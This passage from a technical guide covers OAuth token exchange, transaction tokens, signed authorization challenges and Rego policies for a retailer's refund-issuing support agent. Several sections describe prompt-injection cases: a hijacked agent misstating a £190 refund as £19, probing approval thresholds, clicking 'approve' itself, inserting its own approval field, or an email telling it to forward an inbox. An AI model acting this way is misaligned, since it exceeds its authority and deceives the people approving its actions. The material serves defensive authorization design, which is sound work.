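- Dana doesn't appear in the calculation. A role that can refund £500 gives the same £500 to every caller that its trust policy admits. To apply *U*, the retailer would have to check her limit before the call or write it into the session policy.

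### The opposite rule in the transaction token draft

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) forbids the kind of increase that the refund requires. The rules below come from version 11 of the draft, dated July 2026.

The draft covers what happens inside a company after a request arrives. Suppose a customer's app sends an order for shares to a broker's API gateway, the program that receives outside requests. Several internal programs, called workloads in the draft, may have to act before the gateway can reply. The gateway exchanges the customer's access token for a transaction token at a Transaction Token Service, using RFC 8693. Each workload checks the transaction token and passes it on unchanged. The workloads never receive the access token, because any compromised workload could steal and reuse it.

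Three rules keep authority from growing along the way:

1. The service must ensure that the requested scope is no greater than the scope associated with the subject token.
2. If the service can't determine the subject token's scope from the token or another trusted source, it must reject the request. It must not treat an unknown scope as unlimited.
3. A workload may present an existing transaction token and ask for a replacement. The replacement may permit less or carry extra information, but it must not permit more. It must also keep the same transaction identifier, subject and audience.

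These rules limit a token's permissions but not its lifetime. If the service's policy allows it, a replacement may last longer than the original, but the service can't replace a token that has already expired.

In the notation above, the draft requires *T* ⊆ *S*. If the agent presented its baseline token and asked for `orders:refund`, the Transaction Token Service would have to refuse, even if Dana had already approved. This rule suits the setting because the customer's access token already covers the purchase, so no workload further down the chain should need more. Even without separate ceilings for every workload, a compromised program that prints receipts can't turn a token for reading orders into one for refunding them.

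Comparing scopes can be difficult because the draft lets a company's internal scopes differ from its external ones in both name and meaning. The service needs a way to decide whether an internal scope such as `payments:reverse` fits inside `orders:refund`. More generally, Ibrahim and Li write that attenuation requires an ordering of scopes and that each domain has its own. The names `orders:read` and `orders:refund` don't establish whether one scope includes the other, so the retailer has to define that.

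### What a compliant design presents instead

To get a transaction token for the refund, the retailer must present a subject token whose associated scope already covers refunds. It can do this in at least three ways.

The agent can escalate first. As before, it exchanges its baseline token for an escalation token at the retailer's ordinary issuer, then sends the escalation token to the orders service. A gateway there presents that token to the Transaction Token Service and receives a transaction token for its internal calls. Authority increases once, at the issuer that checks *U*, *A* and *P*, and only narrows after that, so the two approaches are compatible.

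The added authority can come from Dana's own token. When Dana approves the refund, the application that recorded her answer obtains an access token for her with the scope `orders:refund` and presents it to request a transaction token limited to £120 on order 4417. The agent never holds Dana's broader token. The transaction token gives the agent more authority than its baseline token but less than Dana's token, which is the subject token, and the draft requires this reduction from the subject token.

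**A trusted workload can write the subject token.** If a workload has no usable incoming token, as may happen with a scheduled job, the draft lets it create and sign its own JWT. The JWT must identify the workload as issuer, Dana as subject and the Transaction Token Service as audience, and give its creation and expiry times. The required claims don't include a scope. Because the service must reject an unknown scope, the retailer has to provide one from a source the service trusts, such as a record of what this workload may request for Dana.

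A self-signed JWT needs care because its signature proves only which workload wrote it. If the agent could sign one, it could name Dana as the subject without asking her, so the approval application is a better signer. The draft by Tulshibagwale and colleagues also allows an unsigned JSON object whose only required field is the subject. To accept that such a request is for Dana, the service relies on the workload's authentication and on its policy about what that workload may request. The draft does not allow refresh tokens as subject tokens.

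### Replacing the baseline token or adding to it

Once the agent has its new token, it can use it in place of the baseline token or alongside it.

For the refund, the escalation token replaces the baseline token, so the agent sends only the escalation token with its request. AWS role credentials work the same way, because a request made with them has the role's permissions instead of the caller's.

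A supplementary token accompanies the baseline token. The service uses the baseline token to identify the caller and the supplementary token to authorize the particular operation. Transaction tokens have a suitable format for this. The transaction token draft by Tulshibagwale and colleagues gives them their own HTTP header, `Txn-Token`, and prohibits workloads from sending them in the standard `Authorization` header or using them as access tokens. The draft's rationale is that an access token represents a grant of authority to a client, whereas a transaction token represents the context of one transaction.

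If the support agent ran as a workload inside the retailer's own systems, its refund request could look like this:

```http
POST /api/orders/4417/refunds HTTP/1.1
Host: orders.retailer.example
Authorization: Bearer <baseline token>
Txn-Token: <transaction token for the refund>
```

The baseline token's scope in this request doesn't cover refunds, so that token couldn't have been the subject token for the transaction token. The retailer would have had to use one of the three methods above.

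A replacement credential is simpler for the service, which checks a single token in the usual way, but anyone who steals that token can make the refund. With a supplementary token, a thief needs both tokens. The benefit is limited because both travel in the same request, so anyone who captures the whole request gets both.

The service also needs a rule for combining the baseline and transaction tokens. If it permits only what both tokens allow, every upgrade fails, because the first allows only reading and the second only a refund. If it permits anything that either token allows, the agent might pair its baseline token for Dana with a transaction token issued on a colleague's approval. A safer rule is to take the permission to refund only from the transaction token, and to accept the pair only if both tokens identify the same user and agent. A service that doesn't recognize the `Txn-Token`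 header fails safely, because it reads only the baseline token and refuses the refund.

### When a ceiling is missing

An issuer that doesn't enforce *T* ⊆ *S* depends on the remaining limits. In June 2026, Okta published a test of what happens when one of them, *U*, is missing.

Okta set up a finance server that offered employees' pay data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Its scopes were `Salary:Read:Self` for reading one's own pay, `Salary:Read:All` for reading everyone's, and `Salary:Write` for changing anyone's. Of the three users, Charlie, an engineer, could read his own pay. Alice, who planned compensation, could read everyone's but change nothing. Bob, in the chief financial officer's office, could read and change everyone's. An assistant agent made three increasingly broad requests for each user.

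Okta ran the requests under two arrangements. In the first, it registered the agent as an ordinary service application that used an RFC 8693 exchange. In the second, it gave the agent its own identity in the company directory and used Cross App Access, a method based on a flow that Okta co-authored. With Cross App Access, the agent receives a signed assertion naming the user and the agent, then exchanges it for an access token for the finance server.

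| User | Scopes requested | Service application | Agent with its own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie | read own pay | granted | granted |
| Charlie | also read all pay | **granted** | denied |
| Charlie | also read all pay and change it | **granted** | denied |
| Alice | read own pay | granted | granted |
| Alice | also read all pay | granted | granted |
| Alice | also change pay | **granted** | denied |
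| Bob | all three requests | granted | granted |

The entries in bold exceeded what the user could do. According to Okta, the service application path checked the request (*R*) and the application's own permissions (*A*) but not the user's (*U*).

The decoded tokens that Okta published also show why *S* would have been a poor substitute. Charlie's sign-in token under the service application arrangement contained only the scopes `openid` and `Agent:Invoke`, and gave no access to pay data. Even the correct grant, which let the agent read Charlie's own pay, added authority that his earlier token lacked. A strict attenuation rule would have blocked this legitimate request along with the three bad ones, which differed from it in exceeding the user's entitlement.

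The signed assertion for Charlie's refused request listed `Salary:Read:All`, but the finance server's issuer still returned `access_denied`. A scope in the assertion was therefore only a request until the issuer applied its policy. The issuer also refused the whole request, including permission to read Charlie's own pay, so *T* was smaller than the intersection of the limits.

Okta sells the arrangement that did better and chose how to configure the one that did worse. It attributes the result to the identity model alone, but the two arrangements also used different exchange flows. The test shows that an exchange can succeed with valid tokens and the correct user's name and still grant far too much access. It doesn't show that every RFC 8693 exchange has this problem, because an issuer can look up a user's entitlements during token exchange.

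### Token exchange vulnerabilities

Released software has had similar omissions. Red Hat's vulnerability record *CVE-2022-1245* describes an early one in Keycloak. A client application with a valid access token could exchange it for another client's token by naming that client's ID. Keycloak didn't check whether the first client had permission to make the exchange, so there was no effective *A*. With this flaw, the retailer's agent could have named the payroll application and received a token for it.

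Red Hat rated the flaw 8 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated it 9.8. Red Hat scored it lower because it judged that an attacker needed a valid token and a user who logged in to a malicious client. Red Hat's bug report, *CVE-2022-1245 keycloak* (2022), dates the discovery to April 2022 and lists Keycloak 18.0.0 as the fixed version. Token exchange was still a preview feature at the time.

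A 2026 flaw in ZITADEL, another open-source identity platform, is a closer example of escalation. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-56668 Detail*, versions before 4.15.3 did not check that the subject token belonged to the client making the request, or that the requested scopes stayed within the original token's. An attacker could exchange a low-privilege token for one with greater permissions at another application. MITRE's *ZITADEL* (2026), the official record, dates the disclosure to July 10 and rates the flaw's severity at 8.1.

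The scope check missing from ZITADEL is *T* ⊆ *S*, which an escalation design drops on purpose. Dropping it is defensible only where the issuer has specific ceilings to replace it. The retailer could keep attenuation as the default and exempt a short list of operations, such as refunds, for which it has defined *U*, *A* and *P*. An agent that asked for an unlisted scope would then get no more than its baseline token already allowed.

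In January 2026, Keycloak had a flaw in how it enforced *U*. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-14559* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that a privileged client could use token exchange to get access and refresh tokens for disabled users. OSV's *CVE-2025-14559* (2026) lists versions 26.5.0 and 26.5.1 as affected and 26.5.2 as fixed. If Dana left the retailer and it disabled her account, *U* should become empty at once, but this flaw could have let a sufficiently privileged agent keep getting tokens in her name. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-65595*, a security firm's account and not an official advisory, describes another failure of this limit, in which the automation tool n8n issued tokens with every API permission regardless of the user's role.

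A token exchange can also accept identity evidence it should reject. Keycloak lets an organization restrict Google logins to its own Google Workspace domain. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-18214*, an older preview version of token exchange could swap a Google token for a Keycloak one without applying this restriction. Someone with a Google account from a different domain could therefore get in through the exchange even though the login page would have refused them. Red Hat rates the flaw moderate because an administrator must have enabled the preview feature and granted specific client permissions.

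A missing ceiling can be hard to notice in testing. In Okta's experiment, Bob's results were identical under both arrangements because he was entitled to everything. The retailer would miss the fault too if it tested only with Dana. Her limit is £500 and the agent's is £200, so any refund above her limit is also above the agent's, and the issuer refuses it whether or not it checks *U*. The fault would appear only when the agent worked for someone whose limit was lower than its own. If a trainee could refund up to £30, an issuer that didn't check *U* would automatically grant a £45 request, because it is within the agent's limit and too small to need approval.

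## How a service asks for authorization of one operation

So far, the support agent has known which permission to request. But an agent may work with dozens of services whose rules depend on the amount, the customer or the type of order, and it can't know them all in advance. To find out what a refund requires, the support agent sends the refund request with its baseline token. The orders service refuses the request and describes the missing authorization.

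How a service refuses a request affects how much access the agent gets. Two published standards let the service signal a missing scope or an inadequate login, and newer drafts let it describe the operation itself.

### A missing scope

The oldest signal is the error `insufficient_scope`, from Jones and Hardt's bearer token standard. For the refund, it could look like this:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
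WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="orders:refund",
  resource_metadata="https://orders.retailer.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
  error_description="Refund permission required"
```

`scope` lists what the request needed, and `resource_metadata` gives the address of a document that describes the service and identifies its issuer.

Many agents will get this error when they connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP's July 2026 rules, *Authorization* (2026), have the client combine the new scopes with those it requested before, obtain authorization for the whole set, and retry the request a few times at most. The server should list all the scopes the operation needs together, so that the user doesn't get repeated prompts.

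Combining the scopes keeps the agent from losing permissions it needs for other work. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the protocol, links the rule to long tasks in which an agent needs more privileges as it learns more. But each challenge leaves the agent with a broader token, so it gradually builds up standing privilege again. After one £120 refund, the support agent would hold a token for `orders:read orders:refund`, which permits refunds on any order until it expires.

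The specification also lets clients handle the error "in other, appropriate ways". The agent could therefore copy `orders:refund` into a token exchange request, get a separate 60-second token and leave its baseline token unchanged.

A scope is still a poor description of one refund. A Model Context Protocol server may choose which scopes to require based on the details of the request, so the retailer could require a special scope for refunds above £50. But describing each refund exactly would take a separate scope for every order and amount, which would be unmanageable.

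Client software has also been slow to support the procedure. In February 2026, a user of the coding editor Cursor reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* that the editor offered no way to grant a missing scope during a session. The user had to log out and repeat the whole consent process. In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, an account of its own implementation, the software vendor WunderGraph says it tested the protocol's official TypeScript example and found that the problem was not yet solved there either.

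### A stale or weak login

A token can have the right scope even though its user left hours ago. If Dana logged in at nine and the agent requests a refund at four, the orders service may want evidence that she is still present. Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, published by the IETF as RFC 9470, provide an error for this:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
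WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_user_authentication",
  max_age="300",
  error_description="The user must log in again"
```

`max_age` is the longest acceptable time, in seconds, since the user last actively logged in. The `acr_values` field lists acceptable kinds of authentication, such as one that uses a hardware key. The client sends Dana's browser to the issuer with the same values, she logs in again, and the issuer returns a new token that records when and how she did so. Renewing a token doesn't change the recorded login time, so the agent can't use a renewal to make an old login look recent. If Dana can't meet the requirement, the issuer should return an error so that the agent doesn't get stuck in a loop, collecting tokens that the service keeps rejecting.

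Bertocci and Campbell's motivating example is similar to the refund. A shop's service requires a stronger login above a price threshold, which it calculates using logic the issuer can't see. They also point out that the new token doesn't have to replace the old one. If the service accepts the new token only briefly, using it for routine work would cause constant login prompts, so the client does better to keep both tokens and choose between them for each request.

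A client may mistake a stale login for a missing permission and request broader scopes. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026), an article from a vendor of login software, warns that an agent that does this increases its own privileges when nobody may be watching. The article also notes that MCP has no standard way to request a fresher login. WorkOS sells a product to fill this gap, but readers can confirm that the gap exists because RFC 9470 is absent from MCP's list of supported standards.

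A fresh login shows only that Dana is present. She may not know that her new token will authorize a refund on order 4417.

### Missing details about the operation

To describe one refund, a service can use Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), an OAuth extension that adds a structured field, `authorization_details`. The field can specify an action, a location, an amount and whatever else the service needs. A client can request authorization with these details, but RAR defines no error that a service can return to demand them, as Dmitry Telegin pointed out in the mailing-list thread *RAR's equivalent of insufficient_scope* (2025). Vladimir Dzhuvinov replied that `insufficient_scope` would be enough, since it covers insufficient privileges in general. However, its `scope` field has no place for details such as the refund amount (£120) or the order number (4417).

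*OAuth 2.0 step-up authorization challenge proto* (Lombardo, Babeanu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader error, `insufficient_authorization`. The service returns a 403 with a JSON body that describes what the token lacks. In one example, the body describes a €123.50 payment in full, including the recipient's bank account. The service can use the same format to demand a missing scope or claim. The draft leaves the client to decide what to do next.

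In a message to the OAuth mailing list, Lombardo (2026) listed the two greatest difficulties this breadth caused. The range of possible challenges was hard to formalize, and putting the answer in the response body would break protocols such as MCP, which use the body for other information. Moving the answer to a header avoids the conflict but leaves less room.

IETF's *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026), also a draft, is narrower. Its `insufficient_authorization_details` error returns details that the client can act on. Zehavi was still seeking reviews of the draft in June 2026 (*Request for review of draft-zehavi-oauth-rar-metadata*, 2026).

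The step-up authorization draft doesn't define a signature for the JSON body. An agent could therefore change the body before passing it on, and the issuer could not detect the change.

### A signed challenge for one refund

The transaction authorization challenge addresses this by having the service sign its description of the operation. In the May 2026 version of *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, 2026), the issuer responds with a transaction token. The June version (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) replaces that with an access token and leaves most of the procedure unchanged.

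Until now, the agent has been the OAuth client. The challenge draft separates the two roles. The agent attempts the operation, while the client is a program that deals with the issuer. At the retailer, the client could be the support application through which Dana uses the agent. The ten steps then run:

1. The agent sends the £120 refund request to the orders service with its baseline token. It adds the header `Accept-Txn-Challenge: ?1` to signal that it can handle a challenge.
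2. The orders service determines that this refund needs its own authorization.
3. The service signs a challenge describing the refund and returns it with the error `transaction_authorization_required`.
4. The agent passes the challenge, unchanged, to the support application.
5. The application checks the signature, the sender, the intended issuer and the expiry time. It may show Dana the contents before it sends the challenge to the issuer.
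6. The issuer validates the challenge, applies its rules, identifies Dana as the approving party and gets her consent.
7. The issuer returns a token for this refund to the application.
8. The application gives the token to the agent.
9. The agent repeats its refund request, this time with the new token.
10. The orders service checks the token against the challenge and makes the refund.

Someone other than the person the agent works for can approve the operation. If a colleague managed the customer's account, the issuer could ask that colleague for approval in step 6.

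An agent may send the header in step 1 only if it can reach a suitable client. The service must not return a challenge unless that header or other information shows that the client supports the method. This prevents older software from receiving an error that it can't act on.

The challenge is a JWT. Its claims for the refund could be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://orders.retailer.example/api",
  "aud": "https://auth.retailer.example",
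  "iat": 1790000000,
  "exp": 1790000300,
  "jti": "challenge-5f20",
  "txn": "refund-7d1c",
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "refund",
      "actions": ["create"],
      "locations": ["https://orders.retailer.example/api/orders/4417"],
      "amount": { "currency": "GBP", "value": "120.00" },
      "destination": "original payment card"
    }
  ],
  "reason": "This refund needs approval.",
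  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
}
```

`iss` and `aud` are the reverse of those in an access token, because here the orders service is the sender and the issuer is the recipient. `jti` identifies the challenge itself. The four claims that describe the operation and its context are:

- `txn` is the transaction identifier. The new token must carry the same value, which ties it to this challenge.
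- `authorization_details` describes the operation in a form that software can check.
- `reason` explains to a person why the operation needs authorization.
- `act` identifies the agent that made the attempt. It is optional, but if the service includes it, the issuer must consider it and tie the token to the same agent. Another agent then can't use Dana's approval.

The times are in seconds, so this challenge lasts 300 seconds. The draft's example uses the same duration, but the draft doesn't require it.

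### Waiting for Dana's answer

Rosomakho and colleagues add the "waiting for approval" reply that token exchange lacks, by adapting a method that devices such as televisions use for sign-in. The support application sends the challenge to a new address at the issuer, the transaction authorization endpoint. For a refund of £50 or less, the issuer could return a token immediately. For £120, it replies:

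```http
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Cache-Control: no-store
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "transaction_authorization_id": "approval-81b3",
  "expires_in": 300,
  "interval": 5
}
```

Status 200 normally signals success, but here it means only that the issuer has accepted the challenge for processing. The application then polls, asking for the result at least five seconds apart. It can receive these replies:

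| Reply | Meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| `authorization_pending` | Dana hasn't answered | poll again after the interval |
| `slow_down` | the application is polling too often | add at least five seconds to the interval |
| `access_denied` | Dana refused | stop |
| `expired_token` | the pending request ran out of time | start again from the refund request |
| an access token | the issuer authorized the refund | pass the token to the agent |

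The issuer ties the identifier to the application that started the request, so another program can't use a copied identifier to collect the token.

The challenge, the pending request and the final token each have a separate lifetime. In the June examples, the first two last 300 seconds and the token lasts 120 seconds. The retailer can give Dana longer to answer without extending the refund token beyond 60 seconds, because the token's lifetime starts only when the issuer creates it. If she is away and doesn't answer in time, the pending request expires.

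The issuer can also return a link, `authorization_uri`, where Dana can respond, but the issuer has to check who opens it. WorkOS describes an attack on a similar MCP feature in which one user, Alice, starts a process and tricks another, Bob, into completing it. The permission Bob grants is then attached to Alice's session. At the retailer, a dishonest employee might forward a refund approval to Dana as though it were Dana's own. The page should therefore identify who started the request and confirm that Dana is the person answering.

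### Checking the token on the second attempt

Before it pays, the orders service must check that:

- the issuer identified in the challenge created the token
- the token is meant for the orders service and hasn't expired
- its `txn` value matches the challenge
- its `authorization_details` permit the refund and are consistent with those in the challenge
- it is tied to the same agent, if the challenge required that
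- nobody has used it before, if the service allows only one use.

Rosomakho and colleagues recommend single-use authorization for high-impact operations and for those whose effects accumulate with repetition. A refund qualifies because sending the same request twice could pay the customer twice. The 60-second limit alone wouldn't prevent this, since an agent can send many requests in a minute. The service also has to keep a record of which transaction identifiers have already been redeemed.

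The token restricts only the details it contains. If the challenge left out `destination`, the agent could get approval for £120 and then send the money to a different card, because the order and amount would still match. The draft allows, but doesn't require, extra claims that tie the challenge to the original request. WorkOS recommends including a hash of the operation's arguments, a short fingerprint that changes if the arguments change, so that an agent can't get approval for a harmless operation and use it for a different one.

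### When the description is correct but the refund is wrong

Suppose a planted instruction leads the agent to request £190, and the agent tells Dana that it needs £19 for postage. If the agent writes the approval message itself, she may approve £190 without knowing it. A signed challenge shows her £190 because the figure comes from the orders service. If the agent edits the challenge, the signature no longer matches. Rosomakho and colleagues treat the agent's own description of the request as advisory, and prohibit the client and issuer from basing an approval screen or a decision on it.

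Some of this protection would exist without a signature. If the issuer showed Dana the `authorization_details` it received from the agent and put exactly the same details in the token, the agent couldn't show her £19 and receive a token for £190. But the agent could still mislead her about what an identifier means, such as by describing stored card number 7 as the customer's original card. The orders service knows whose card that is, and the signature lets Dana rely on the service's description.

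The signature doesn't help if an attacker has influenced the agent's choice of operation. A customer might send a doctored photograph of a broken lamp, and the agent might believe it and request a £120 refund on order 4417. The challenge would have the correct order, amount and card. Its `reason` claim gives the reason the refund needs approval but doesn't justify the refund itself, so Dana may still depend on the agent for that justification.

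The optional `reason_uri` claim can narrow this gap by linking to a page that the orders service controls. The page might show the delivery record and the customer's earlier refunds, which Dana could compare with the agent's explanation. The link helps only if she reads the page, and how carefully she reviews requests is a separate problem.

The challenge can also help an attacker, because the agent can read it. If `reason` said "Refunds above £50 need approval", a hijacked agent would know to try £45, and the issuer might grant several such refunds without asking Dana, even though each challenge would be accurate. Vaguer wording avoids giving away the threshold, though an agent could find it by experimenting. The draft recommends including as little information as possible, partly because challenges may end up in logs.

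All of this assumes that the agent can't control the approval screen. The draft leaves each deployment to decide how the agent connects to the client. If the retailer's agent operates Dana's browser, it might open the issuer's page and press "approve" itself. A valid signature wouldn't prevent this. The issuer would need a confirmation that the agent can't supply, such as Dana's touch on a separate security key.

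### The fit with transaction tokens

Rosomakho's May text used the transaction token format, which Tulshibagwale and colleagues designed for use within a trusted domain, but it didn't fit that format's rules well. The token's audience was normally the service that issued the challenge. If the orders service passed the refund token to an internal payments program, that program might reject it because the token listed a different service as its audience. A replacement token wouldn't fix this, because it must keep the same audience. The May text allowed an application profile, a set of additional rules for a particular use, to specify another audience, such as the whole domain.

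The scope rules were a larger problem because a transaction token can't permit more than the subject token behind it, and the May flow didn't specify a subject token. The client submitted only the challenge and its own identification. The baseline token couldn't serve as the subject token, so the issuer would need other evidence of authority, such as a token for Dana that covered refunds.

The two designs also give the token to different parties. In IETF's *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), the agent calls a service's external endpoint with an ordinary access token, and the endpoint requests the transaction token. In the May challenge text, the token passed through the client to the agent.

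The June version avoids these conflicts by returning an access token. The agent sends it in the usual `Authorization` header, and services can apply their existing checks and protections. The issuer may narrow the operation in the challenge but must not broaden it, so *T* ⊆ *R* in the earlier notation. The request *R* is now a description signed by the orders service. The baseline token's authority, *S*, no longer limits the result, so the issuer still has to enforce the ceilings for Dana and the agent.

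The orders service can exchange the new access token for a transaction token if it needs to call other internal programs. The June draft describes authority in `authorization_details`, but under the transaction token draft, the Transaction Token Service compares scopes and rejects a subject token whose scope it can't determine. Either the issuer should therefore add `orders:refund` to the access token, or the Transaction Token Service needs a trusted rule that translates the details into a scope.

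### What the retailer can use now

Anyone can submit an internet-draft, and each version expires within six months. People can still use a draft after the expiry date listed below, but its fields may change or the proposal may be abandoned.

| Error | What the service asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| `insufficient_scope` | a named permission | published standard, used in MCP |
| `insufficient_user_authentication` | a fresher or stronger login | published standard since 2023, not in MCP |
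| `insufficient_authorization` | missing scopes, claims or operation details | draft; the June 2025 version expired on January 1, 2026 |
| `insufficient_authorization_details` | operation details | draft from January 2026, under review that June |
| `transaction_authorization_required` | approval of one signed operation | draft; the June 2026 version has an expiry date of December 27, 2026 |

In each of these cases, the service detects the problem, but sometimes only the issuer can. Judith Kahrer proposed the OAuth Client Challenge Protocol in the May 2026 message that Lombardo answered. She was concerned that an agent's existing grant may go beyond what its user currently wants. Her protocol would let the issuer demand more evidence before it decides on a token request. She compared it to multifactor authentication for clients. The retailer's issuer could use it during a token exchange to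 ask the agent for proof that Dana approved the refund.

The retailer doesn't have to wait for the IETF to choose among these proposals. It controls the orders service, the support application and the issuer, so it could implement the June challenge privately and update all three if the draft changes. Tools from other companies probably wouldn't support the challenge, so for those the retailer could use `insufficient_scope` to prompt a separate token exchange and get Dana's approval through its own page.

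## How the issuer decides: rules, context and human approval

When the support agent requests a refund token, the policy decision point determines whether the rules allow it. This component may be part of the issuer or a separate program that the issuer queries. Policy enforcement points then carry out the decision. The issuer is one because it grants or withholds the token, and so is the orders service because it accepts or refuses the refund.

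### The decision as a function

The decision depends on seven kinds of input:

*decision* = *f*(user, agent, operation, resource, parameters, context, history)

For the refund, the user is Dana and the resource is order 4417. The parameters are the amount and the card that will receive the money. Context includes the time and any approval Dana has given, and history includes the agent's earlier refunds.

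The result can be a denial, the requested token, a narrower token or a request for approval. If the issuer requests approval, it runs the function again after Dana answers.

Narrowing works well for time, so the issuer can grant 60 seconds when the agent asks for an hour. Narrowing an amount is riskier because an agent that asked for £250 and got a token for £200 could request the other £50 separately, and a £50 refund needs no approval. Denying the £250 request is safer.

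Many access systems make a simpler check. In the relationship-based model that Ibrahim and Li build on, Check(*u*, *ℓ*, *o*) returns yes if user *u* has relation *ℓ*, such as owner or viewer, to object *o*. Their engine, OpenFGA, can also attach conditions to a relationship. This approach works well for deciding whether an agent may see a customer's orders, but a rule about today's total refunds needs a running count from another source.

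*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common agent frameworks, found that they control which tools an agent has but don't authorize each call by default. With those defaults, an agent with a refund tool can try to refund any order for any amount, and only the issuer or the orders service can stop it.

### The refund policy in Rego

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy decision point. The retailer's rules could look like this, with amounts in pence:

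```rego
package refunds

default decision := "deny"

within_limits if {
  input.operation == "refund"
  input.destination == "original payment card"
  input.amount > 0
  input.amount <= data.users[input.user].refund_limit
  input.amount <= data.agents[input.agent].refund_limit
}

approved if {
  input.approval.approver == input.user
  input.approval.agent == input.agent
  input.approval.order == input.order
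  input.approval.amount == input.amount
}

decision := "issue" if {
  within_limits
  input.amount <= 5000
}

decision := "issue" if {
  within_limits
  approved
}

decision := "ask" if {
  within_limits
  input.amount > 5000
  not approved
}

grant := {
  "scope": "orders:refund",
  "order": input.order,
  "amount": input.amount,
  "destination": input.destination,
  "lifetime_seconds": 60
} if decision == "issue"
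```

`input` holds the facts of this request, while `data` holds the retailer's limits, 50000 for Dana and 20000 for the agent. Every line inside a rule's braces must be true for the rule to apply. If no `decision` rule applies, the default is to deny. `grant` describes the token to issue, so the token lasts 60 seconds regardless of the lifetime the agent requested.

| Request | Within both limits? | Above £50? | Approved? | Decision |
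|---|---|---|---|---|
| £30 | yes | no | no | issue |
| £120, before Dana answers | yes | yes | no | ask |
| £120, after Dana approves | yes | yes | yes | issue |
| £250 | no, the agent's limit is £200 | yes | makes no difference | deny |

Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, returns only "allow" or "deny". To get the "ask" result, the retailer could have Cedar evaluate the £120 request twice, first without an approval and then as though Dana had given one. If only the second evaluation returns "allow", the issuer should ask her.

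Rules written in code can be tested, but they can still be wrong. If someone mistakenly types 500000 for Dana's limit, the policy decision point will apply a £5,000 limit. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism assumed an honest policy author and left authoring mistakes unaddressed.

### Which inputs the issuer can trust

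A correct policy can still produce a wrong decision if an attacker controls its inputs. A customer's message can influence some of those inputs, because the agent reads the message before it writes its request.

| Input | Where the issuer gets it | Can a planted instruction change it? |
|---|---|---|
| user | the validated subject token | no |
| agent | client authentication and the actor token | no |
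| order and amount | the agent's request | yes |
| price paid, delivery status | the orders service's records | no |
| approval | the program that recorded Dana's answer | no, if the agent can't operate that program |
| earlier refunds | the issuer's or the orders service's records | no |
| reason for the refund | the agent's explanation | yes |

The agent supplies both the amount and the reason for a refund, but the token limits only the amount. An agent that asks for £40 to avoid approval gets a token for only £40. The agent can also claim that a lamp arrived broken, and the refund will work even if that is false.

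Suppose the retailer adds a rule that refunds for damaged goods don't need approval. If the issuer takes the reason from the agent, a customer can bypass Dana by putting the word "damaged" in a complaint. The issuer should look for the courier's damage report instead. A company record is only as reliable as the people who can write to it, so a "reason for return" field that customers fill in is no better than the complaint.

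The issuer also has to keep trusted and untrusted inputs apart. If it copied the agent's whole request into `input`, the agent could include an `approval` field and approve its own refund. The issuer should build `input` itself and accept only the order, amount and destination from the agent.

Authenticating the agent doesn't show that it is behaving well, since a hijacked agent still has its genuine credential. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) therefore treats model output, tool results and messages from other agents as untrusted, even when the sender's identity is certain. Authority comes only from signed session data that the agent can't edit.

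In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) give the example of an agent with permission to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. The payment, order and delivery receipt are all valid, but the computer arrives with an administrator's credential. To catch such mismatches, their system quarantines a new resource until it has read the provider's authenticated record of what the resource can do. If that record is missing or ambiguous, the agent can't use the resource.

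### Fixed rules and rules derived from the task

The refund policy suits a narrow job. A general assistant may have thousands of operations available, and nobody can write rules for every task in advance. Several designs therefore derive an agent's permissions from the task.

*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) uses text retrieval to choose permissions. A small model converts each permission and the user's request into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The issuer selects the closest matches to the request from the permissions the user has, up to a fixed number. It writes them into a token that agents can narrow and pass on without contacting the issuer again. This saves time within a task, but an agent that needs a permission outside the original set must return to the issuer.

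In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) describe a system that starts from the agent's plan. It finds the OAuth scopes that permit each step, arranges them from narrow to broad, and calculates a minimal set that covers the plan. It then asks the user for any missing permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether this minimal set is unique. For example, permission to issue a refund and permission to issue a gift card might each be enough to settle a complaint, and neither includes the other. Least privilege alone then can't determine which permission the agent should get.

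Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write rules about tools and their arguments. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. The model writes an initial policy that permits only a search for that email.
2. The list says to summarize recent emails and post the summary on Slack, so the model proposes permission to read emails and send Slack messages.
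3. A solver, a program that can prove logical statements, checks whether the new policy permits any call that the old one didn't. It does, so the change needs approval.
4. The agent learns the user's Slack name, and the model proposes limiting messages to that name. This only removes permissions, so Progent applies it automatically.
5. A later email contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If the model falls for it and proposes permission to send email, the solver detects another expansion and Progent requests approval again.

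Progent applies a new policy automatically only if it permits no calls that the current policy forbids. The language model can propose a broader policy, but it can't put that policy into effect without approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warned that malicious tool results might cause Progent's updates to relax its limits. The approval requirement guards against this, but it still depends on the judgment of whoever answers the request.

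The coding-agent design in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) sets the maximum permissions for a whole task before any repository text or tool output is available, so text planted in those sources can't influence them. For the same reason, Progent bases its initial policy only on the user's request.

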